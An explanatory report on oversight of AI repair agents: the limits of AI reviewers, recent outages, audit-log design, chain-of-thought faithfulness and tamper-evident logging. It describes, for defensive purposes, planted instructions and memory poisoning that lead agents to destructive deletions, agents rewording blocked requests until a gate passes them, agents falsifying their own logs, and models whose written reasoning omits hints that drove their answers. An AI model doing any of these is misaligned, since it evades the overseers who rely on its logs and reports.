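At 400 changes a week, this is the difference between about 42 and about 250 bad changes a year. The checker may have scored 90% in a test and still perform this badly if the test used planted errors rather than errors the writing agent tends to make.

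A checker can miss 60% of a writer's errors even if the two agents are not identical. Suppose it misses every error that comes from a cause the two have in common, and 10% of the rest. If s is the fraction of errors with a common cause, the overall miss rate is s + 0.1(1 − s), which reaches 60% when s is about 56%.

By the same formula, adding more agents of the same kind helps little. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of bad changes would together miss one in a thousand. But if the checkers all share the cause behind 56% of the writer's errors, they will together miss at least 56% of bad changes, however many checkers there are. This is a serious weakness in letting several agents approve moderate-stakes actions.

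Researchers have measured such correlations in several kinds of task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard estimate of the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

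With nine judges and the measured average of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

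Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. An agency still gains by upgrading because better models make fewer errors, but it should not expect the remaining errors to be more independent.

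These studies used legal questions, forecasts and text labels, and some of the models are old. There is less evidence on code review. He et al. show that AI reviewers can cover most of a company's changes, but do not show how many faults the reviewers catch. They note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers.

In a study of scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. If code review works similarly, an agency gains more by adding one AI reviewer to a human reviewer than by replacing the human with three AI reviewers.

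### How to make the checks more independent

Supporters of AI review can reply that an agency can choose models whose errors overlap less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula above, two models at the low end count as about 1.7 independent votes, and two at the high end as only about 1.25. An agency would have to measure the overlap on its own code, because company names and marketing are a poor guide to it.

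It can also give the checking agent separate inputs. The checking agent should read the original flaw report and the changed code, but not the writing agent's explanation of why the fix is correct. Its instructions should come from the security team, not the agent that assigned the repair. The checking agent still has to read the code, so comments there can mislead it too.

Fixed tests also help, because an agent's arguments can't change the result of a test that doesn't use a model. The portal's existing test for caseworkers would fail on the broken fix whatever the writing agent believed about who uses the page. But a test checks only what its author thought of. If the writing agent also writes the test, a misunderstanding about the claimant number will probably affect both the fix and the test, and the broken fix will pass.

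Suppose these measures cut the share of errors with a common cause from 56% to 20%. The checker's miss rate then falls from 60% to 28%, and 0.56% of all changes are bad and get past it. If fixed tests catch half of those, 0.28% remain, or a little over one bad change a week at the agency with 400 weekly fixes. This is much lower than the original 1.2%, but still higher than the 0.2% that a truly independent checker would miss on its own. These numbers are again invented, and a real agency would have to measure its own by planting errors.

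Human review needs the same protection. An official who opens a fix and sees "AI review: no problems found" is much like a radiologist looking at a suggested rating. For the most serious changes, the official should record an opinion before seeing the AI reviewer's. This takes longer, which is another reason to keep the number of such changes small.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures at large organisations in November 2026 showed how much damage an ordinary change can do. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists problems at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the NSA within about a week. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages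 were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

On 12 November, a defect in Windows disabled many of the servers that connect users to Microsoft's email service, according to the company's *Post Incident Report* (2026). The defect caused trouble only when maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the remaining ones, and North American use was at its peak. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect arrived in a July update, which passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without problems. The tests had concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe. At the worst point of the outage, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

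A second reviewer looking at the same test results in July would probably have approved the update too. A staged release would not have caught the defect either, unless it coincided with all three conditions. Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers wrote a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. This weakens the case for unattended repair, which relies heavily on rollback. The delay also shows a weakness of revert rates, because anyone who calculated one in October would have counted the July update as a success. Microsoft said the outage did not stem from AI or agents.

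The cause of the FAA's failure on 13 November is less clear. Its network became unstable at 17 of 22 regional air traffic control centres, and the government stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the network contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to fibre made worse. The router's maker says its device worked as the installer had configured it. In its own account, dated 15 November, the FAA said the root cause was still under investigation.

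The FAA's early findings pointed to two sites, and L3Harris had been installing a new router at one of them. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. Containment ended the emergency before anyone had a permanent repair, and the case for switching off the portal's downloads is similar. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find the problem, a complaint about monitoring after a change rather than review before it.

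Only the NSA's outage has a public link to security patching. The classified network its staff use to communicate began to fail on 17 November, during what the NSA called "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching after October's alert about flaws in PHP had caused some systems not to restart as expected. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the situation who confirmed this explanation. A later report, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), states that the disruption lasted three days and cites sources who said the agency's intelligence work continued.

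Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws, but Matishak's source did not know whether AI or people had found the one that led to the NSA's maintenance. No official has attributed the failed restarts to an agent. The outage is therefore evidence that patches can break important systems, but only weak evidence about who should install them. It also counts against treating suppliers' patches as harmless, and those are the patches that supporters of unattended repair would approve in advance.

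It is also unclear how much haste was to blame. The NSA's work came about three weeks after CISA's October deadline for PHP, and CISA's deadlines, including the new three-day limit, bind civilian agencies and not the NSA's classified network. In his explanation, Clayton did not say whether staff had first tried the patches on spare machines or how many people had approved the work. The network is presumably much harder for outsiders to reach than a public website, so the daily chance of an attack through an unpatched flaw was probably low. If so, the NSA had time for a slow review, and even a mediocre reviewer would have been worth the delay.

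## What an audit log must contain to reconstruct an agent's action

Reviewers, human or AI, will let some bad changes through, and the agency then has to work out what happened. Its servers already keep logs for this, but engineers designed most of them to record the actions of people and fixed programs. A typical entry gives a time, an account, an action and a file. It does not show which agent acted, who set its task or what the agent had read, and the 02:14 entry for the "deploy" account lacks the same information.

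Those gaps matter less when an employee or an ordinary program made the change, because an investigator can interview the employee or read the program's code to learn why it replaced the file. Neither method works well for an agent. Its answers in an interview are just more model output, and nobody can read a model's workings the way they read code. The log therefore has to hold much of what an investigator would otherwise get from interviews and source code.

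### Actions that fit more than one explanation

An audit log must record the agent's authority for each action, because other detail cannot substitute for it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines a delegation as a grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. It proves that different assignments of actions to delegations can produce identical ordinary audit logs and traces.

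Suppose one agent at the benefits agency works on two tasks overnight. A security officer has asked it to repair the upload function, and a records officer has asked it to clear out temporary files. The log shows six actions under the agent's account, including the deletion of a folder of claimants' documents. If no field links actions to tasks, then based on the log alone, each action could belong to either task, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments. An investigator can guess from file names and timing, but the guesses get worse when tasks overlap or the agent retries failed steps.

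Mishra and Sharad propose attaching a delegation identifier to each action as it happens. A session number is a poor substitute because one delegation can span several sessions and agents. The log must also record which delegation gave rise to which, so that an investigator can find everything done under the records officer's request, including work the agent passed to others. They propose adding this information through a gateway between agents and their tools. Both work at Splunk, Cisco's log-analysis company, which has an interest in better logs, but their proof does not depend on any product.

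A delegation identifier shows whose authority the agent used, but not why it acted. If text planted in a file led the agent to delete the folder, the deletion would still appear in the log under the records officer's task. The investigator also needs the agent's inputs to find the cause.

### The fields an investigator needs

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Agent identity and run number | Which agent acted, and during which run? |
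| Human identity | Who set the task, and who operates the agent? |
| Delegation chain | Through which people and agents did the authority pass, and when did it expire? |
| Model and system-prompt versions | Which model and which standing instructions produced the decision? |
| Inputs retrieved | What had the agent read, and where did it come from? |
| Tool call with arguments | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
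| Result | What did the tool do, and what did it return to the agent? |
| Gate decision | Which rule allowed, refused or escalated the request? |
| Approval | Who agreed to what, and when? |
| Synchronised time | In what order did events on different machines happen? |

The identity fields are useful only if each agent has its own account. Operators often edit the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model before any task, so the log needs to include the prompt's version number and the agency needs to keep the old versions.

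The log should record the arguments of every tool call, because an entry that reads only "database query" could describe an agent looking up one claim or deleting every claim. It should also record refused requests. If the gate blocked a deletion and the agent then reworded the request until it passed, the final entry alone would look like an ordinary permitted action.

Inputs are the hardest field to record correctly, because what the model receives at step 80 may differ from what someone typed at step 1. In long runs, the program around the model often replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. An officer's instruction not to touch production could appear at the start of the log but be missing from the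 text the model had when it acted. An investigator who saw only the original instruction would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

An input can also come from an earlier session. Shah and Kathrotia describe an agent that reads a web page with a planted instruction and saves part of it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves that memory and takes a forbidden action. The later session's log would show only a retrieved memory, so each memory needs a link to the page it came from.

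Shah and Kathrotia report that other researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks actions against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Timestamps also need reasonably accurate clocks. If two machines' clocks can be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂, an investigator can be sure of the order of two events only when their recorded times differ by more than e₁ + e₂. If each clock may be two seconds off, an approval and an installation recorded three seconds apart could have happened in either order, and the investigator could not tell from the times alone whether the agent waited for permission.

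### A record of one production change

This invented record covers the release of the portal fix. The agency now has an orchestrating agent that assigns repair tasks, and the writing agent can ask the deployment service to release an approved package.

```
record      4127-31, follows 4127-30
time        2026-12-04 14:22:09.142 UTC, clock error under 10 ms
agent       writer-02, run 7f3a
delegation  D-881: staff-118 > orchestrator-01 > writer-02, expires 17:00
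model       model-x 2026-10, system prompt version 12
inputs      flaw report R-212; portal source a83f; test results T-640
tool call   release(package e7b4, target portal-live)
gate        rule set 14: approval required, approval valid, allowed
approval    A-560 by staff-204 at 14:05:31, package e7b4, serial 0093
result      deploy-service installed e7b4 on 40 servers; access test passed
```

- **Record.** This is entry 31 for change 4127. Naming the previous entry makes a missing one noticeable.
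- **Time.** The clock error lets an investigator judge whether the order of nearby events is reliable.
- **Agent.** The run number leads to the full agent trace, which holds the steps before this one.
- **Delegation.** A member of staff gave the task to the orchestrating agent, which passed it to the writing agent. The authority had not expired.
- **Model.** An investigator can look up the exact model and instructions in use that afternoon.
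- **Inputs.** The agent had read a flaw report, one version of the source code and a set of test results. The codes point to stored copies.
- **Tool call.** The agent asked for one package on one system. "e7b4" is a shortened hash of the package.
- **Gate.** The rule-set number matters because an action that was permitted in December may have been forbidden in October.
- **Approval.** A second member of staff approved package e7b4 about 17 minutes before the release.
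- **Result.** The deployment service made the change, and its own test confirmed that one claimant could not open another's document.

A program can check much of this. The same hash appears in the tool call, the approval and the result, so the servers received the package that the official approved. The approver does not appear in the delegation chain, but to confirm that staff-204 took no other part in the repair, the program would also have to read the earlier entries for change 4127.

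The record does not show whether staff-204 read the code before approving it, and an investigator would have to open flaw report R-212 to see whether it contained planted text. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds a field for the step of the agent's plan that each tool call served, which lets an investigator find the calls an agent made after its plan changed.

### Auditable Agents and the Auditability Card

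An agency can have a long log and still be unable to decide whether an agent broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability means that someone can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to do this. Auditing means reconstructing what happened from that evidence. If the system never recorded a field, even excellent auditors cannot recover it after an incident.

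Nian and colleagues distinguish three possible results of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log lacks the information to tell. They show that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the result is always the third, however many entries there are. For example, a log that never records who wrote each fix cannot be used to check the rule that nobody may approve a fix they wrote. When designing a log, an agency can therefore list its rules, work out which fields each one needs and check that the log includes them.

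Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a set of six questions that the developer of any agent system should answer. They filled in part of the card for Aegis, a policy gate that some of them built.

| Question on the card | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and policy decision |
| Which stages of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation |
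| Which rules can a program check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored beside the call |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate caller and session, and only part of the chain above them |
| What protects the record from alteration? | Digital signatures and linked hashes |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery |

The card would suit government purchasing because it reveals gaps that a product demonstration might not show. Aegis does well on most of the card's questions, but an agency relying on Aegis alone could not always trace an action to the official who set the task.

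Delay is a weak reason for leaving fields out of an audit log. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Nian and colleagues' other measurements are less directly related to logs. Their scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical, but most were flaws such as tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers treat these findings as a sign that the projects would also do poorly in an audit, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

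They also tested a way to recover some information when logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identities, its accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. This could help with a disputed report that several agents wrote together, but it would not show which agent deleted a database.

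All three sets of results come from tools the researchers built themselves. The researchers did not fully audit any deployed system, and they examined no commercial systems.

### What tracing standards and tools record

Agencies can use OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting traces and logs, instead of inventing their own log format. It divides a program's work into spans, each of which is one operation with a start time, an end time and a status. *A^2E* (2026), which presents an auditing tool built on the standard, explains that related spans share a trace identifier and that each span can point to the one that led to it. An investigator can follow these links from an agent's run to a model call and then to the tool call it triggered.

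OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these spans common names and fields so that tools from different companies can read them. The W3C Trace Context standard defines how one service passes a trace identifier to the next, but agents do not always use it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an IT operations system whose five agents each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs afterwards. Passing the trace identifier from agent to agent would remove that step.

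These standards cover the sequence of events much better than the authority behind them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, lists what a span for a tool call may omit, including the human objective, the policy decision and the delegated authority. An agency can add these as extra fields, but must define them itself and make every agent use them the same way.

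*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) compared six trace formats by running one example of each through the same program. The program looked for seven things: inputs, the policy applied, the operator's identity, the limits of the agent's authority, the model's reasoning, the action, and the state of the system afterwards.

| Format | Missing or incomplete in the example |
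|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Agents | Reasoning |
| OpenAI Agents | Reasoning |
| LangSmith, a commercial tracing tool | Reasoning, state afterwards |
| Anthropic Claude tool use | Reasoning, policy |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Reasoning, policy, limits of authority, state afterwards |
| Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools | Reasoning, policy, operator's identity; inputs and state afterwards incomplete |

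Every example showed what the agent did, but none contained the model's reasoning in a form the program could use. Solozobov found the same pattern in the public record of the Replit deletion, which shows the destructive command but not the policy or limits of authority that applied to the agent. The examples were short and handmade, one for each format, so the table is a guide to what an agency should check, not a ranking of products.

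Shah and Kathrotia measured how much the missing fields matter by planting faults, such as a lost constraint or a reused approval, in 120 simulated runs and trying to find the step where each fault began. They found the right step in 10.8% of runs using spans in the OpenTelemetry AI format, and in 16.7% using only a log of tool calls. Records of everything that entered or left the model's working text, its memory and its approvals raised the figure to 98.3%. When they removed the links showing where each piece of text came from, it fell to 48.3%.

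The improvement would probably be smaller in real incidents, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and also designed the records that caught them. The fall to 48.3% still suggests that logs should record the origin of an agent's inputs in more detail than most tools do. Their records fit inside ordinary OpenTelemetry spans, so an agency can add the fields without replacing its collection software.

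### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Most current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Some researchers want agencies to keep this text because it may be the only record of why an agent acted. Suppose the portal agent deletes the rule that lets caseworkers open documents. The tool calls show the deletion, but the reasoning might show that an old code comment led the agent to treat the rule as obsolete.

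*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues for storing an agent's reasoning as structured evidence as it occurs, because investigators cannot in general rebuild it from the program's saved state. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say operators should monitor internal reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, is more cautious. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) accepts that the written reasoning may not perfectly reflect a model's computation but considers it often "meaningfully correlated with high-level reasoning processes".

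Critics point to experiments in which a model's written reasoning omits what drove its answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

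Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. Answers are much shorter than reasoning texts, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, an agency that stores only an agent's final messages keeps the less revealing text.

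Defenders of written reasoning dispute what these experiments measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) contends that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The results also depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *monitoring monitorability*, OpenAI researchers argue that strict faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, as long as the text helps people identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

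That standard suits monitoring for dangerous behaviour better than investigating its cause. A monitor can stop a deletion without knowing what prompted it, but an investigator will struggle to tell whether a planted comment prompted the deletion if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the comment.

A simple calculation shows how much silence is worth. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a planted comment caused a change, and the agent's reasoning does not mention the comment. Let f be the chance that the model mentions an influence of this kind when there is one, and assume that it never mentions one falsely. The probability that the comment was the cause is then

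(1 − f) / (2 − f).

| Chance that the model mentions a real influence | Remaining probability that the comment was the cause |
|---|---|
| 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 43% |
| 39.7% (lowest in Young's study) | 38% |
| 89.9% (highest in Young's study) | 9% |

If the agent doesn't mention the comment, the investigator can nearly rule out its influence when the model is the one that most often discloses what it relies on, but learns very little when the model is the one that discloses this least often. With either model, an explicit statement that the agent was following the comment would be much stronger evidence than the lack of any mention. However, these disclosure rates come from exam questions, and an agent working through a long repair may have to write down more of what it relies on.

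Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what that reasoning contains. The researchers concluded that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor this way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

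The sceptics have the better argument about whether an agent's written reasoning is proof, but an agency should still keep it, label it as model output and use it to decide where to look next. If the agent wrote that it made a change because a test failed, investigators can check the tool results to see whether the test failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatic checks for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, which apply the same idea while the agent is running.

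### Why rerunning the agent may not reproduce the action

Engineers often investigate an ordinary bug by running the program again with the same input, but an agent may act differently on the second run. Its model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different choice early on can lead the agent to open a different file and change what it does afterward.

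If each step of a rerun has a 95% chance of matching the original, a 30-step run has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of matching at every step. Setting the model to always pick the most probable word reduces the variation, but small numerical differences between runs can still change the result.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also list variations in the model's input text and changes in its environment as causes. By the time anyone investigates the portal, someone may have fixed the flaw, edited the web page the agent consulted or switched to a newer model. Logged tool results help because an investigator can give the agent the results it originally received instead of what the tools would return now.

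A complete copy of the text sent to the model may not be enough to reconstruct an agent's action, because the server that runs the model can keep a cache of earlier calculations to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which an agent abandoned a line of work but the server kept the cache. The leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text no longer appeared in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend that the log record the cache's identifier or note that the supplier does not reveal it.

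Reruns can still show what an agent is capable of. If it deletes the folder in 3 of 20 attempts, this combination of model, instructions and inputs can lead to the deletion. If it never deletes the folder in 20 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Neither result establishes what caused the original deletion, so reruns cannot replace a record made at the time.

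### Large and repetitive logs

Recording all of this makes it harder to find the entries that matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that long reasoning chains and large amounts of context make agents' logs very big. Much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight.

The repetition comes largely from how agents work. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding program usually sends it the whole history each time. If each of n calls adds m kilobytes, a log that stores every request in full holds

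m × n(n + 1) / 2 kilobytes.

If each log entry held the full text the model received, a run of 200 calls that each add 5 kilobytes would fill about 100 megabytes, although it contains only 1 megabyte of different text. The agency can instead store each piece of text once, under its hash, and have each log entry list the hashes of the pieces the model received. Shah and Kathrotia's records work in a similar way and average 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand records, not counting the stored text.

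This method loses no information, whereas a model's summary of the log could omit a line that an investigator needs. However, if someone deletes the stored text behind a hash, the entry still proves that the agent received something but no longer shows what it was.

The joint guidance recommends storage-efficient logging that keeps critical information, but does not specify which fields are critical. It does recommend that systems log by default and keep a unified log of all exchanges between agents, so that investigators do not have to piece together separate logs. It also recommends recording the tools each agent used, the information it retrieved and any change to its identity or privileges. Tool results should be human-readable, which matters when an inspector general's staff have to understand an entry without help from the engineers who built the agent.

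## Protecting logs from the agents they record

Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a patching agent that deletes firewall logs simply because an insider asks it to and its permissions allow it. Investigators can then no longer use those logs to see what the insider did on the network, however detailed the logs were.

The insider needed only access to the agent, and an outsider could get the same result by planting the request in text the agent reads. The agent's log is just as vulnerable. The practitioner's post *When the AI lies to its own logs* warns that if an agent can write to its own log, a planted instruction can tell it to suppress or falsify entries.

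### Who may add, read and delete entries

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in enclaves with "no write access to logs". They also say that a person must review any request to delete logs, but this safeguard is much weaker because a policy gate can hold a deletion request only if it recognises one. An agent with broad file permissions could instead overwrite a log with an empty file, or change a setting so that the firewall stops logging. Removing the agent's write access to the logs and their settings prevents both.

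Many agent products do not protect their logs from the agents they record. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that coding agents write their own audit records to files that their tools can modify. Even a log described as append-only, meaning that programs can add entries but not change old ones, may be easy to alter. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed format for agents' memory, the software only adds entries, but anyone who can write to the database file can delete them.

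At the benefits agency, the policy gate could pass a copy of every tool call to a separate recording service, which would write the log. The permissions might then look like this.

| Party | Add entries | Read entries | Delete entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agents and their operators | No | No | No |
| Recording service | Yes | No | No |
| Investigators | No | Yes | No |
| Administrators of the log store | No | No | Only with a second person's approval |

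No one should have authority over both the agents and the log store. Someone who did could tell an agent to do something and then remove the evidence.

US rules require only part of this. NIST offers several stronger versions of AU-9, its control for protecting audit logs, but its baselines include only three of the five listed here.

| Stronger version of AU-9 | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|
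| Write logs to write-once media | None |
| Store logs on a physically different system or component | High-impact |
| Protect logs with cryptography | High-impact |
| Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Moderate- and high-impact |
| Require two people to approve moving or deleting logs | None |

If the agency rated its portal as moderate-impact, it could meet the baseline and still keep the logs on the server that the agent patches. By contrast, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) calls for a central logging facility at every classification level, and for logs to be protected against unauthorised modification and deletion at every level too.

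### Forwarding and write-once storage

Forwarding means sending each log entry to another system soon after a server writes it. NIST explains that when records are stored separately, an attacker who compromises the audited system does not automatically compromise its records. Attackers are known to alter or delete local logs to delay detection, according to the security company Blumira's summary of 2024 event-logging guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

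In the firewall scenario, forwarding would have preserved everything except the newest entries. If a firewall writes 50 entries a second and forwards them once a minute, up to 3,000 entries exist only on the device at any moment, and an agent that deletes the local log destroys them. The *Information security manual* therefore calls for systems to send entries as soon as possible after the events occur.

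An agent with administrator rights might also stop the forwarding program. The central store cannot prevent this, but it can raise an alarm when a server that normally sends entries every second stops sending them. The store also needs to limit how much each source can send. If it overwrites its oldest entries when full, an agent could erase evidence by generating millions of harmless events.

Write-once storage protects entries after they arrive. On a recordable disc, for example, a drive can write each part once and cannot change it afterwards. NIST does not count USB drives or tapes with a write-protection switch as write-once, since someone can flip the switch back. Cloud providers sell a software equivalent that prevents a file from being deleted before a set date, but in some configurations an administrator with special permission can lift the lock. The agency should check whether its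 own configuration allows this. It also needs a second copy in case someone destroys the disc or closes the cloud account.

### Hash chains

Hashes can reveal alterations in a log that somebody managed to change anyway. Hashing the whole file once a day would leave each day's entries unprotected until evening. A hash chain instead gives every entry its own hash, which also depends on all the entries before it:

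hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and || means joining two values end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose a log has three entries: at 02:10 the patching agent starts, at 02:12 it deletes the firewall logs, and at 02:15 it finishes. Someone later changes the second entry to "installs patch". The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

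| Entry | Hash stored in the original log | Hash calculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent starts | 4c1a | 4c1a |
| 2. Agent deletes the firewall logs (changed to "installs patch") | 9d07 | 61f8 |
| 3. Agent finishes | b35e | 2ea4 |

If the attacker changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 61f8 instead of the stored 9d07. The attacker can replace the stored hash with 61f8, but the third hash depends on the second, so the auditor now gets 2ea4 for the third hash instead of the stored b35e. To hide a change to one entry, the attacker must therefore also recalculate every hash after it.

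Anyone who can write to the whole log can recalculate the hashes, because the calculation uses no secret. Once the attacker has also replaced b35e with 2ea4, all three entries match their hashes and the auditor's check passes. The auditor can detect the change only if somebody stored b35e where the attacker could not reach it. If the recording service had sent that hash to another department at 02:16, comparing it with 2ea4 would show that someone had rewritten the log. The auditor would still need an untouched copy of the log to find out which entry the attacker changed and what it originally contained.

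The outside copy should include the number of entries as well as the latest hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents that design genetic sequences, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If an attacker deletes the last of three entries, the first two still match their hashes, and the log looks as if it only ever had two.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested such a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated agent events at ten points. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event because their design stores each event's hash in the next one, and the last event has none after it. The chain also never revealed a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows them to different people.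 Each version is consistent, so only a hash published outside the system can show which came first. With outside hashes added, the researchers detected every fork and every other alteration.

These checks add little overhead. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, while a model takes seconds to respond.

### Proving one entry among a million

An inspector general may need to verify one log entry without seeing the rest, which may contain claimants' personal data. A hash chain is poorly suited to this because the inspector would need the other 999,999 entries to check the first of a million against the latest hash.

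A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the recording service hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, calculates H(a || b) and H(c || d), and then hashes those two results together. The last hash, called the root, depends on all four entries. The agency stores the root elsewhere.

To prove that the third entry was in the log, the agency gives the inspector that entry, the hash d and the combined hash H(a || b). The inspector hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a || b), and compares the answer with the stored root. This proof includes two hashes for a log of four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a proof for one entry among N needs about log₂ N hashes. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

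The proof shows only that this entry was in the log when the service calculated the root, not that the agency has handed over every relevant entry. An agency could prove that an official approved a change at 14:05 but leave out an entry from 14:10 in which the official withdrew the approval.

### Signatures and outside timestamps

The recording service can digitally sign each root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who can alter the store but lacks the private key cannot produce a convincing replacement for a signed root. Nian and colleagues rank log integrity on four levels, from none to append-only, hash-chained and signed. Of the agent systems and other approaches they surveyed, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

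If the key that signs a log is stored on the server where the agent runs, an intruder on that server can rewrite the log and sign the new version. The recording service should therefore keep the key on separate hardware. A signature also does not prove when it was made, so someone who steals the key in December could sign a false log dated October.

An outside timestamp prevents backdating. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the agency sends the log's root hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. The authority never sees the log entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) stresses that without an outside party of this kind, a tamper-evident log still requires people to trust whoever runs it.

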